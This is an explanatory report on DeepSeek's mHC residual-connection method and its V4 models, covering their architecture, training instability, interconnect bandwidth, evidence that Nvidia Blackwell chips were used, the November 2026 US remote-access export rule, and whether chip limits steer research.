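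The analysts quoted by Business Insider made more accurate predictions than the headlines did. Su said DeepSeek would "definitely" use mHC in its next model, and it did. Sun doubted that DeepSeek would release a separate R2, because it had already merged R1's improvements into V3, and thought mHC was more likely to appear in V4. Sun was right on both points. Both versions of V4 can answer directly or reason at length first, and DeepSeek redirected users of its older reasoning service to the smaller version.

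## April 2026: mHC in DeepSeek-V4

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, both of which use mHC. The paper *DeepSeek-V4* says mHC was added to strengthen "modeling capability" and credits the model's efficiency mainly to a new form of attention. This account fits the measurements in the mHC paper better than it fits January's reports that mHC makes training cheaper.

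### A much larger test

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights, billion | 671 | 284 | 1,600 |
| Weights used per token, billion | 37 | 13 | 49 |
| Layers | 61 | 43 | 61 |
| Residual streams | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Experts to choose from in each layer | 256 | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Training tokens, trillion | 14.8 | 32 | 33 |
| Training arithmetic, 10^24 FLOPs | 3.3 | 2.5 | 9.7 |

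The last row uses the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token. By that measure, V4-Pro took three times as much arithmetic as V3 and about 1,500 times as much as the 27-billion-parameter model in the mHC paper.

DeepSeek kept the paper's settings of four streams and 20 Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds. V4-Pro's 61 layers contain 122 steps, twice as many as the 27-billion-parameter model. If signals grew at the same average rate per step as in the earlier tests, HC's measured gain of 3,000 would become about 12 million, and mHC's gain of 1.6 would become 2.6, which should be harmless. These figures are extrapolations because DeepSeek did not publish the gain in V4.

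The engineers again put mHC's overhead at 6.7% of the pipeline's main phase. They refer readers to the mHC paper for details, so this figure may come from the same measurement as the earlier one.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much mHC improved V4, because the company reports no comparison with a version that lacks it. V3.2, released in December 2025, is a successor to V3 of the same size. Before its final tuning, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks while using about a third as many weights per token. DeepSeek attributes this to a combination of better architecture, data and training. On BBH, the reasoning test where mHC had most helped a 27-billion-parameter model, V4-Pro scored 87.5 and V3.2 scored 87.6. The engineers write that they kept many components after only preliminary validation, to reduce risk, and that they want to reduce the design to its essentials.

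### Where V4's savings come from

DeepSeek's most prominent efficiency figures for V4 are for very long texts. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% as much arithmetic as V3.2 to generate the next token and 10% as much memory for earlier tokens. Most of these savings come from compressed attention.

V3 compressed the record that it keeps of each earlier token. V4-Pro merges the records of several tokens into one, and its layers alternate between two ways of doing so:

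- **Compressed sparse attention** makes one merged record for every four tokens. A small scoring network then picks the 1,024 most relevant merged records, and the model reads only those.
- **Heavily compressed attention** makes one merged record for every 128 tokens, and the model reads all of them.

Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged, so the model has exact records of the nearest words. For a million tokens, the first kind of layer stores 250,000 merged records and the second about 7,800. The scoring network still has to go through all 250,000, but it uses 4-bit numbers, so each comparison takes little computation.

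These settings imply that V4-Pro's merged records for a million tokens take up about 4.5 gigabytes, plus half a gigabyte for the scoring network. At V3's rate of 70 kilobytes per token, the same text would need 70 gigabytes, nearly the whole memory of an H800. Part of the saving comes from storing most of each record in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

The advantage depends on the length of the text. Attention takes little computation in a short text, so the number of active weights matters most, and V4-Pro uses about a third more of them than V3.2. mHC adds computation, so it doesn't contribute to the saving at any length.

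Gordon (2026) reported in the Fortune article *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic. Gordon linked Chinese developers' low prices to the export controls, saying the controls had forced them to make their models more efficient. If that is true of V4, compressed attention is a better example of that efficiency than mHC. However, prices are a poor measure of efficiency because they also depend on how much profit a company wants to make.

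### Loss spikes

DeepSeek reports "notable instability challenges" in training V4, even with mHC. The training loss would suddenly spike, and rolling back to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the spikes returned. DeepSeek never had to roll back when training V3, which used ordinary residual connections.

The engineers traced the spikes to outliers, or extreme values, in the expert layers. mHC's main constraint keeps the mixing matrices from enlarging the signal, but it doesn't limit the computation inside a layer. If an expert produces an outlier, the write weights pass it into the streams.

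DeepSeek found two remedies. The first limits the values inside each expert. An expert calculates two lists of numbers and multiplies them entry by entry. DeepSeek restricted one list to values between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, so no product can exceed 100 in size.

In the second remedy, anticipatory routing, the router selects experts using slightly older weights than the rest of the model uses. The engineers suspected that routing and outliers were reinforcing each other, and used the delay to try to break the cycle. Training takes about 20% longer while anticipatory routing is on, so the software turns it on only after a spike and later turns it off. DeepSeek says this keeps the total overhead negligible, and that it does not fully understand why either remedy works.

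V4 is also larger than V3 and has different attention and a different method of adjusting the weights, so comparing the two models cannot isolate mHC's effect on stability. Still, V4 is evidence against the suggestion in some January coverage that mHC would spare developers the cost of restarted training runs.

### Routing without a machine limit

V4 also drops V3's rule that each token could use experts on at most four machines, which DeepSeek had introduced to reduce InfiniBand traffic. The engineers write only that they redesigned how they divide the model among chips to keep training efficient.

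This could mean that DeepSeek now has faster links, but V4-Pro also sends each token to six experts instead of eight. If DeepSeek spread each layer's 384 experts evenly over eight machines, as it did with V3's 256, six experts chosen at random would be on 4.4 different machines on average. Sending a token to that many machines would take 0.79 microseconds at InfiniBand's practical speed, compared with 0.72 under V3's limit of four machines.

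DeepSeek has not published V4's actual layout, but the calculation shows that the limit would have saved little time even on the old network, and it would sometimes have kept the router from choosing the highest-scoring experts. Dropping the limit is therefore weak evidence of new hardware.

### How much interconnect bandwidth is enough

V4 addresses slow links between chips most clearly with software that transfers data while the chips compute. The software divides a layer's experts into small groups, called waves. While one wave computes, the tokens for the next wave travel to their chips and the results of the previous wave travel back. DeepSeek developed this method to get better performance "under lower interconnection bandwidth requirements". In DeepSeek's tests, models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than with software that handles these steps separately.

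Waves can hide all of the communication only if it takes no longer than the computation. The engineers worked out what this requires for V4-Pro:

1. A token arrives at an expert as *h* = 7,168 numbers. The expert has three tables of weights with *h* × *d* entries each, where *d* = 3,072 is the expert's inner width. Each entry takes one multiplication and one addition, so the work comes to 6*hd*, or about 132 million FLOPs.
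2. The token travels to the expert at one byte per number, and the result travels back at two bytes per number. Together that makes 3*h*, or about 21,500 bytes.
3. Dividing the two gives 6*hd*/3*h* = 2*d*, or 6,144 FLOPs per byte.

A link that carries 1 gigabyte a second is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOPs a second. With more bandwidth than that, the link is no longer the bottleneck, so DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance instead of continuing to add bandwidth. Wider experts can work with slower links, because the arithmetic grows with *d* and the traffic does not. V4-Flash's experts are 2,048 wide, as V3's were, so they need 1.5 times as much bandwidth for the same amount of computing.

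Nvidia's specifications can be used to apply the threshold to particular chips. Nvidia rates the H800 and the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and each processor in a GB200 system at about 5,000 trillion. The relevant link speed is the speed in one direction.

| Chip and link | One-way speed, gigabytes per second | FLOPs per byte at rated speed | Within V4-Pro's limit of 6,144? |
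|---|---|---|---|
| H800, NVLink | 200 | 9,900 | No |
| H100, NVLink | 450 | 4,400 | Yes |
| GB200, NVLink | 900 | 5,600 | Yes |
| H800 or H100, InfiniBand | 50 | 39,600 | No |

On paper, the H100's NVLink is fast enough for V4-Pro, but the H800's is not, because Nvidia slowed it to comply with the export rule.

Chips run well below their rated speed. NVLink's practical speed of 160 gigabytes a second is enough to hide the communication as long as an H800 computes at no more than 980 trillion FLOPs a second, and the chips that trained V3 averaged 385 trillion. InfiniBand's practical speed of 40 gigabytes a second is enough for only about 250 trillion if no two experts share a transfer. InfiniBand would therefore remain the bottleneck on either Hopper chip when experts are spread over several machines. A GB200 system largely avoids the problem because its NVLink connects up to 72 processors.

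The GB200's ratio is close to V4-Pro's limit, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek designed the model for the GB200. The H100 meets the limit by a wider margin, and the width of the experts also affects the model's quality and size. The limit also leaves out the traffic between pipeline groups, which mHC increases.

### The chips behind V4

Press reports on the day of the release differed on whether DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Gordon wrote that DeepSeek "said it used" Ascend processors for training, but did not cite a statement. The Standard reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used.

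DeepSeek's technical report supports The Standard's account. Its main text does not give the type of training chips, their number or the chip-hours, all of which DeepSeek had published for V3. The engineers do write that they validated the wave method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the speedups they give are for running a model, and they released only the Nvidia version.

The claim that Huawei's chips did some of V4's training came from Huawei, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026). The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which also drew on Reuters, narrowed this to part of V4-Flash's training. V4-Flash took only about a quarter as much arithmetic as V4-Pro. Gordon may have attributed Huawei's claim to DeepSeek. Quartz (2026) noted that the division of the work between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips was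 unknown.

Huawei's other announcement that day was about running the finished model. Che, Baptista and Master (2026) reported in *Huawei Ascend supernode to support Deepseek V4* that Huawei's supernode, a large system of linked Ascend 950 chips, would fully support V4. According to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek gave a version of V4 to Huawei several weeks in advance, but not to Nvidia or its American competitor AMD. Gordon reported that DeepSeek also expected to lower V4-Pro's price once Huawei was making more Ascend 950s, which suggests that DeepSeek planned to run the model on those chips.

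Before the release, an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls. Reuters could not find out how the official knew, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The official and Huawei could both be right if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for most of V4's training and Ascend chips for part of V4-Flash's training.

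Several details in the technical report fit that division. The engineers call their own machines a "GPU cluster" and Huawei's chips NPUs. They checked whether their kernels' results matched those of Nvidia's CUDA software bit for bit. They also wanted results to match exactly between training and later use, which would be much harder with chips from two makers. V4 does some of its attention arithmetic in 4-bit numbers. Hopper chips have no dedicated circuits for this, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950 do. Evidence that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips emerged in November.

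The amount of computing needed to train V4 does not show which chips DeepSeek used. At the speed DeepSeek measured for V3, the arithmetic would take about 7 million H800-hours for V4-Pro and another 1.8 million for V4-Flash. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have handled both in about six months if they ran nothing else.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes a later experiment in which a research group that included Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to adjust all of V4-Pro's weights. The group started from the finished model, so its work shows that Ascend chips can handle late-stage training at this size, but not that DeepSeek used them to train the model from scratch.

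V4 can run on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek tested part of its software on them. Huawei's claim to have supplied chips for some of the training is plausible, but DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed it. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek trained either model mostly on Ascend chips.

### Distance from the frontier

In April, DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best models by about 3 to 6 months. It based this on reasoning tests, in which V4-Pro at its highest effort setting fell slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap varied widely between tests:

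| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.1 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Apex | Very hard competition math | 38.3 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 57.9 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Computer tasks at a command line | 67.9 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 3,206 | 3,168 | 3,052 |

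The estimate was already slightly out of date when DeepSeek published it, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 that same week.

DeepSeek has since replaced V4. In September, DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion weights and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek reported that it outperformed V4-Pro, and from 14 September sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, pending the release of V4.1-Pro. By mid-November, the release list on DeepSeek's website still had no V4.1-Pro. The newest model listed was an October update to V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek described as faster and less wordy, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

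V4.1-Flash keeps mHC in the more efficient, single-pass form. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows that the model also includes Engram, the lookup table that can be stored outside the AI chip's memory.

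## November 2026: evidence of Blackwell chips, and tighter rules

The January coverage of mHC assumed that DeepSeek couldn't get Nvidia's best chips. But three weeks before the paper came out, the American news site The Information had reported in *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025) that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells, which US rules bar from China. In November 2026, a study of DeepSeek's published weights gave the allegation its first technical support. Four days later, the US restricted a legal way Chinese companies had been using such chips abroad.

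### Smuggled or rented

The Information relied on unnamed sources. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After server companies inspected the installations, smugglers took the installations apart and shipped the equipment to China.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", though it pursues any tip it receives. Nvidia was denying only one elaborate method, and DeepSeek could have obtained Blackwells in other ways.

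DeepSeek had a plausible reason to want Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* explained that the chips have circuits that speed up sparse attention, and mentioned earlier reports that DeepSeek had struggled with the performance of Huawei's chips. V4 turned out to use sparse attention.

The Trump administration official made the accusation about V4 in February 2026. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official said the Blackwells were in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before the release. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department answered Reuters, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for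 Deepseek's next big release*. That summer, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

The location matters legally because shipping a Blackwell chip to Inner Mongolia without a license breaks the export rules, while renting time on one in Thailand generally did not. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export. Data centers abroad could therefore serve Chinese customers with chips barred from export to China, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

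### How published weights reveal a chip

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published evidence that anyone can check. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* identifies the type of chip that generated a model's initial weights, using only the finished weights that developers release.

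Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. A formula generates them from a single number, the seed, so that engineers can repeat a run exactly. The chip divides this work among many threads, small tasks that run side by side. Each thread has its own fixed sequence of numbers, and the threads take turns filling the list of weights. The arrangement therefore depends on how many threads there are. In a toy example with threads A, B, C and D, the start of the list looks like this:

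| Place in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

After the first three places, the two lists never agree again. Real chips run 2,048 threads on each of their processing units when they fill a large table, according to Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, an explanation of the study. The number of processing units differs between chip types:

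| Chip | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

If the threads take turns as in the toy example, only the first 270,336 numbers from an H800 and a GB200 with the same seed would match. That is less than 0.03% of a table of a billion weights.

Training changes most of the weights but leaves traces of their initial values. Weights for tokens that never appear in the training text barely change, and many others remain weakly correlated with the values they started with. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces, then tested it on weights the search had not used.

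Even a faint trace can be conclusive if there are enough weights. With a million weights, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.001, so a surviving correlation of 0.05 would be 50 times the noise, or 50 sigma. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best accidental match in the whole search would reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that match Blackwell ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test the lab reports reaches 20 sigma.

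V3 matches Hopper, as expected, since DeepSeek had disclosed that it used H800s. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs of American chips, as the official had predicted, it did not remove this one.

The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained partly on GB200s, matches the GB200 or GB300. DePue reproduced the matches for V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips.

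AMD's MI300X, which also needs a license for China, can produce the same layouts if its owner configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. To rule it out, DePue looked for starting values that the two companies' chips would calculate slightly differently. According to Owen, V4-Flash had 377 such values, and its weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for V4-Pro and the other four models, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a laboratory would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

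### What the fingerprint leaves open

The fingerprint dates from before training, so it doesn't prove which chips did the training. The inference is still reasonable, because training software normally creates the starting weights on the same cluster that will train them. But one model in the study, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, carries traces of two chip generations. Most of its weights match Hopper, and a small part match the B200 or B300. Huawei's claim that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training could also still be true, as long as DeepSeek created the starting weights on Nvidia chips.

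The weights don't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Tom's Hardware reports that smugglers prefer servers with eight B200s to the GB200 system, a full rack of 72 processors that is harder to move discreetly. On that basis, smuggling is a more plausible explanation for V4-Flash than for V4-Pro, which a rented cluster abroad would easily explain. This is weak evidence, since someone who smuggles servers may also be able to smuggle racks.

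The study does not conclude that anyone broke the export rules, although some coverage was less careful. According to Owen, TechCrunch wrote that the restricted chips had trained the models.

Unemployment Labs also estimates how many chips each training run needed, assuming that the chips that created the weights also trained them:

| Model | Matching chip | Number of chips, best estimate | Range |
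|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, has the same seed as K3 and may be a later version of it, so it adds little independent evidence.

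These numbers come from arithmetic, not from the fingerprint. For V4-Pro, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOPs.
2. A GB200 processor can do 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At the 35% utilization that the study assumes, it does 875 trillion.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 3.1 million chip-hours.
4. A cluster of 2,250 chips would finish in 57 days.

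DePue's estimated total for V4-Flash and V4-Pro, 3,000 to 4,000 chips, agrees with the "several thousand" in The Information's report. The report is therefore plausible, but the estimate can't confirm the number, because DePue assumed how long the runs lasted. Half as many chips running for twice as long would fit equally well.

### What follows for mHC

DeepSeek's mHC paper doesn't name the chips used for its 27-billion-parameter runs, so they could have been H800s, Blackwells or something else. The timing suggests DeepSeek had access to some Blackwells by then. The American official told Reuters on 23 February that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on them. If the main run was complete by that date and took at least two months, it began no later than the last week of December, just before DeepSeek published mHC.

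In that case, the premise of the January coverage was partly wrong, and DeepSeek was probably not limited to slower, older chips. Bloomberg had written only of a lack of "free access", which remains accurate, since neither smuggling chips nor renting them abroad counts as that.

DeepSeek could still have been short of chips. At the chips' rated speeds, 2,250 GB200 processors do the work of about 5,700 H800s, or 2.8 times the cluster that trained V3. ByteDance was due to get access to about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Unemployment Labs cites. That report implies a price of $70,000 per chip, at which V4-Pro's cluster would cost about $160 million. A company with only a few thousand chips, even excellent ones, has good reason to look for designs that get more out of each one.

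Having Blackwells wouldn't have changed DeepSeek's case for mHC much. The method's main overhead is memory traffic, which by the rough calculation used earlier slows an H800's forward pass by about 6% if no other work overlaps with it. A GB200 processor has 2.4 times the H800's memory bandwidth and does the arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast, so the slowdown would be about 7%.

V4's 4-bit attention arithmetic does suit Blackwells better than H800s, though DeepSeek may have chosen it with Huawei's Ascend 950 in mind.

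### The rule on remote access

On 16 November, BIS filed a rule against renting chips abroad, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centers in third countries. The rule came amid a scandal over Jensen Huang's reported ties to an executive at a Singapore-based company that the US suspects of smuggling AI chips into China. Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive and returned on 23 November.

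A supplier now needs a license if it knows its advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million on the scale BIS has used for single chips since 2022. An H100 scores close to 16,000, so about 750 reach the threshold. A GB200 processor scores about 40,000 (5,000 trillion operations × 8 bits), so 300 are enough.

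| Task | Time on 300 GB200 processors |
|---|---|
| All the published runs in the mHC paper | About 31 hours |
| V4-Pro's main training run | About 14 months |

A Chinese laboratory can therefore still do research like mHC on rented chips without approaching the threshold, but it can't train a model of V4-Pro's size in a reasonable time while staying below it. Splitting the work among several sites would not easily avoid the threshold, because BIS adds up the chips in data centers that are networked to work as one, and training a single model requires that kind of network.

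The rule also applies when a data center switches to Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, even if the operator wasn't party to the original sale. It requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements in the rule about whether such arrangements were legal before November "contestable", so operators may also face disputes over their earlier arrangements.

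The effects appeared within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data center plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant for ByteDance. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that remote access provides roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*).

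Under the rule, Chinese companies may lose more expected growth in computing power than current capacity. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress expected the overseas computing power available to them to rise from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

DeepSeek has few quick substitutes at home. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some American licenses, and that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of them waiting in Hong Kong. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told them that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. This is also a problem for DeepSeek's reliance on Huawei, because in April DeepSeek tied cheaper access to V4-Pro to Huawei's production of more Ascend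 950s.

### How many restricted chips reached China

DeepSeek's clusters would be a small part of the trade if the research firm SemiAnalysis is right. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in the firm's newsletter, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At about two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be some 750,000 chips.

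Their public evidence comes from customs data. The server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan records to China. Different recording methods explain part of the gap. China lists goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they are first sent, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no license.

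Nanos and colleagues argue that the prices show the servers contain AI chips. Servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. They count at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026. At $70,000 per chip, that would buy about 160,000 chips drawing 0.3 gigawatts, a fifth of their 1.5-gigawatt total. The rest has to come from earlier shipments, from routes such as re-exports from the United States, which they believe to be the largest source, and from private data that outsiders can't check. The public figures make large-scale smuggling look likely, but the 1.5-gigawatt total is much less certain.

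### Forecasts of a wider gap

In April, DeepSeek estimated that it was 3 to 6 months behind the best models. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible gap of up to nine months. Ahmed blames the export controls, the immaturity of China's own chips and software, and an American crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to say how much of it the chip rules caused.

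Ho expects new Chinese models to come out much more slowly and the problem to worsen over the coming months. He thinks start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who see a short-term loss of chips and a stronger incentive for Beijing to develop its own.

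Testing these forecasts against published models will take a while. Existing data centers can serve their Chinese customers until mid-February, and a training run like V4-Pro's takes about two months or more, so the first large models this deadline could delay are those that would otherwise appear around April 2027.

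## Do chip limits steer research? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

A shortage of chips can push a laboratory toward designs that need fewer of them, but it can also leave the laboratory with too few chips to find and test such designs. Most of the January 2026 reports that linked mHC to the export controls mentioned only the first effect, which economists have discussed since the 1930s.

### Induced innovation

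In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. If wages rise, for example, factory owners have more reason to pay for labor-saving machines. A laboratory that can't buy more chips faces similar pressure even if the price of a chip stays the same, because every chip-hour used for one experiment is unavailable for another.

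In 1960 the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter objected that companies want to reduce their total costs, and a dollar saved on machines is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. A rise in one price therefore doesn't determine where inventors look for savings. They may look where savings are easiest to find, or where the company spends the most. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), computing makes up a large share of the leading AI laboratories' costs, so even laboratories with unrestricted access to chips have a strong motive to get more out of them.

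In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu showed that scarcity has two opposing effects. It makes an input expensive, which rewards inventions that make the input more productive. But it also leaves fewer units of the input for such an invention to improve, which lowers the reward. With chips and researchers as the two inputs, the long-run result is

technology for chips / technology for researchers ∝ (chips / researchers)^(σ − 1)

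The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, researchers are a poor substitute for chips. Export controls that halve the number of chips per researcher would then raise the ratio on the left by a factor of 0.5^(−0.5), or about 1.4, and shift invention toward getting more out of each chip. If σ is 2, the same controls would halve the ratio and shift invention the other way. Acemoglu's model therefore shows that scarcity doesn't always attract invention, although the model is only a loose fit for a laboratory that invents for its own use, because it describes inventors who sell to a whole economy.

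For DeepSeek, the prediction also depends on which chips it was using:

| If DeepSeek mainly had | The scarcest resource would be | Induced innovation would favor | Does mHC fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s | Links inside a machine | Sending less data over those links | No |
| H20s | Arithmetic | Using memory bandwidth to save arithmetic | Yes |
| Chinese chips with older memory | Memory capacity and bandwidth | Keeping less data in fast memory | No |
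| Too few chips of any kind | Chip-hours | A better model per chip-hour | Yes |

DeepSeek hasn't named the chips it used for the mHC experiments. The theory is hard to refute in this case, because anyone who already knows the design can pick the row that fits it. V3 is a fairer test because DeepSeek said it had H800s.

### Three views from a Beijing panel

Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, discussed the scarcity of computing power at a panel in Beijing on 10 January 2026. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he estimated that American computing power exceeded China's by a factor of 10 to 100. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while his own side used most of its chips just to meet delivery requirements.

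Lin also saw an advantage in having few chips, because it forces a laboratory to optimize its algorithms and chip software together, which richer laboratories have little incentive to do. mHC is a good example of such work, since DeepSeek developed the mathematical constraint along with kernels to run it efficiently. Even so, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the field within three to five years at 20%, and considered that optimistic.

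Two other panelists gave reasons for efficiency that don't depend on export controls. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher formerly at OpenAI, said Chinese teams were very good at "doing more with fewer GPUs" but preferred problems that someone had already shown to be solvable. He attributed this caution to the economy, the business environment and culture. mHC fits his description as well as it fits Lin's, because ByteDance had already shown that hyper-connections worked. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu, questioned whether spending another $1 billion or $2 billion on scaling was worth it if the improvement was tiny. An American company could ask the same question.

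At the same event, Lin gave an example of how a shortage changes experiments. His team couldn't run every training experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion, which needs about a quarter of the arithmetic for the same text. Using smaller models this way is common but risky, because some problems may only become apparent at larger scale, as happened with HC's instability. A laboratory that couldn't run DeepSeek's larger test might have put HC into its next big model without knowing it was unstable. Outside groups later saw the instability in models with less than a billion parameters, but they already knew to look for it.

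### Liang's account

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has blamed the export controls for holding the company back. In a July 2024 interview with Waves, part of the Chinese business publication 36Kr, he said that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted from ChinaTalk's English version, *Deepseek*). He was answering a question about fundraising, not model design.

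The interviewer also asked why DeepSeek worked on new architectures when most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama. Liang replied that DeepSeek needed new structures to get stronger models from "limited resources". He said China's best model designs and training methods needed about twice as much computing as the best foreign ones to reach the same result, and that less efficient use of data doubled this to four times as much. DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps. It would have had that motive without export controls, though the gaps matter more when a company can't make up for them by buying more chips.

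Liang gave a different kind of explanation for latent attention, the method that compresses a model's record of earlier tokens. He said a young researcher studied how attention designs had evolved and decided to try an alternative, which a team then spent months getting to work. Liang also said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training chips without approval, but that management assigned resources to an idea once it showed promise. Scarcity may therefore have had little influence on which ideas researchers tried, but more on which ones the company developed. DeepSeek hasn't published a similar history of mHC.

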